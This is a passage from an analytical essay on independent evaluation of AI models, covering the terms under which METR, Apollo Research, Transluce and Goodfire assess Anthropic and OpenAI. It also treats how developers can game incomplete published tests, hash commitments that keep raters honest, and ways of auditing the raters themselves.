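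In *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can remove non-public information from them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take more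 on trust than with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies and, apart from stated exceptions, had no redactions that were important to its conclusions.

METR has nevertheless published criticism of Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed part of one of the company's risk reports and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and question framing.

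OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. The detailed terms differ:

- *Apollo Research* has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.
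- *Transluce* takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve its staff, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined.
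- *Goodfire* reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, a possible conflict of interest that a ban on fees would not cover.

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls far short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

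The right to disclose redactions is valuable because without it, readers couldn't distinguish a complete report from a censored one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. But disclosing a redaction doesn't restore the missing evidence. If the operator of the clinic's classifier let a rater publish an overall score of 92% but removed the separate score for children, a children's clinic would learn from the disclosure that something was missing, but not whether to stop using the service.

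Delays also harm an accuracy rating more than a study of a company's management, because the rated service is more likely to have changed by the time the rating appears. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A rating service that buys ordinary accounts can publish without the operator's approval, unless the terms of use forbid it, but it can't see the operator's logs or unreleased models.

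### When a test covers too little

An honest rating can still harm users if it leads operators to neglect whatever it leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to do well on every task users need, but knows about only some of these tasks, while the developer wants a high score. The paper proves that no fixed, published test with gaps can guarantee the best outcome for users, because the developer has no incentive to work on anything outside the test.

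Secrecy can help even with tasks the rating service has never thought of. Suppose the operator can spend its budget on raising the classifier's accuracy by two points on chest scans or by six points on wrist scans. The service has only chest scans. If it says so, the operator will work on chest scans. If the service says only that it will test one kind of scan, and the operator thinks chests and wrists are equally likely, then work on chest scans would raise the expected score by one point and work on wrist scans by three. The operator will therefore work on wrist scans, even though the service can't test them.

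This works only while the operator overestimates the test. Each time the service runs the test, the operator sees another batch of chest scans. Suppose the operator starts from even odds, as if it had already seen one batch of each kind. After three batches of chest scans, it will estimate a one-in-five chance that the next batch will be wrist scans. Work on wrists would then raise the expected score by only 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for chests, so the operator will switch to chests. The rating service has to obtain some wrist scans before then.

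Fresh chest scans would stop the operator from memorising answers, but they would also confirm that only chest scans affect the rating. To fix this, the service needs to add the kinds of case it has been missing. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators find these gaps through users' reports of failures and regular reviews of what the test covers.

The model also gives a limit on how quickly repeated tests can mislead. Suppose users need *N* kinds of task, the evaluator reveals *k* of them in each round, and the developer starts with beliefs that match users' needs. After *t* rounds without any widening of the test,

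users' loss ≤ 4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. Since users can never lose more than *B*, this limit is informative only while *kt* is less than a third of *N*. With 400 kinds of task and eight in each round, it stops guaranteeing anything in the 17th round. With 32 in each round, it does so in the fifth.

Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score noisier. If the evaluator shifts a fraction ρ of its test towards the gaps each round, and scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ, Truong and colleagues suggest using

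*k* = σρ*N* / (√(ρ*N*) − σ)

tasks, provided ρ*N* is larger than σ². With *N* = 400 and σ = 0.4, this comes to about three tasks a round if the evaluator corrects 10% of the test each time, and about four if it corrects 20%. The formula treats a unit of variance in the score as exactly as bad as a unit of loss to users, which is arbitrary. Its direction is more useful than its exact answer: an evaluator that fills gaps faster can afford to reveal more.

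Truong and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds with 400 exam questions that drew on eight skills. The evaluator initially tested only four of those skills. Users' loss kept growing without correction, but with correction it rose at first and then fell. The losses were small and the developers were simulated, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

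In practice, adding tasks may be the slow part. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public suite of language-model tests, added only about 20 tests in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. A service that keeps a record over time must also link each expanded test to the old one, as the clinic does when it replaces its scans.

### Checks on the rater

Wohnig and colleagues propose publishing a hash of a test before using it, and the questions once they are retired. This would also work for a rating service, which should include its weights, marking rules and testing dates in the hashed file so that it can't change them after seeing the scores.

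The file also needs a long, secret random number to prevent an operator from finding the answer key by trying every possibility. Suppose an operator has all 400 scans in its logs, knows the layout of the file and is unsure of only 20 diagnoses. Without the random number, there are only about a million possible answer keys, and a computer could quickly hash each one until it found a match.

A hash doesn't prove that the questions were fair or that the service kept them secret from a favoured operator. A dishonest service could also publish hashes of ten different tests and later reveal only the one with the highest score. If each test had 400 scans, the best of the ten scores would typically be about two points too high by luck. Users should therefore insist that the service reveal every test whose hash it has published.

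Competing raters make it harder for one company to distort public understanding of a model's accuracy, but they can all make the same mistake. All three leading credit agencies underestimated the risk of mortgage securities. Model raters could take questions from the same faulty source or use the same language model to mark answers. Operators can also quote whichever rating is most favorable. If three honest services each test a classifier that is 92% accurate on a different set of 400 scans, the highest of their scores will average about 93.2% by chance.

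Comparing two raters is also too imprecise to reveal a small distortion. Even if both are honest, their scores can easily differ by up to 3.8 points, so a service that quietly added three points to its scores would probably go undetected. Raghavan proposes that the US financial regulator judge each credit agency's accuracy against its rivals' and withdraw the licence of any agency that performs badly. To do the same for model ratings, someone would first need to collect enough confirmed outcomes to tell which rater was most accurate.

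Outsiders who re-mark a sample of answers can find wrong diagnoses in the key and marks that the service has altered. They have to see those questions, so each outsider is another possible source of leaks. If the service published a separate hash for every question, each with its own random number, it could show them 80 of the 400 questions and prove that these belonged to the original test. Outsiders can't tell from re-marking whether the service invented the classifier's replies or threw away a bad run. To catch that, they would have to send some of the questions to the classifier themselves, before the operator was likely to have changed it.

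Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could revoke the accreditation of auditors who do poor work. The government would approve its standards. Unlike a volunteer, such a body could demand a rating service's complete records, including discarded runs. It would still need a way to detect a service that kept a second, false set of records.

Finally, users can compare a rating with their own experience. If a clinic checks 50 of its own diagnosed scans, its score has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so it could detect only a large error in the rating. If all 50 clinics did this and pooled their results, they would have 2,500 scans and a standard error of about half a point. A pooled score of 88% against a published 92% would be strong evidence that the rating did not describe the service these clinics receive. The clinics could not tell from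 those figures alone whether the rating service had been dishonest, the operator had given the rating service special treatment, or their patients were harder to diagnose.
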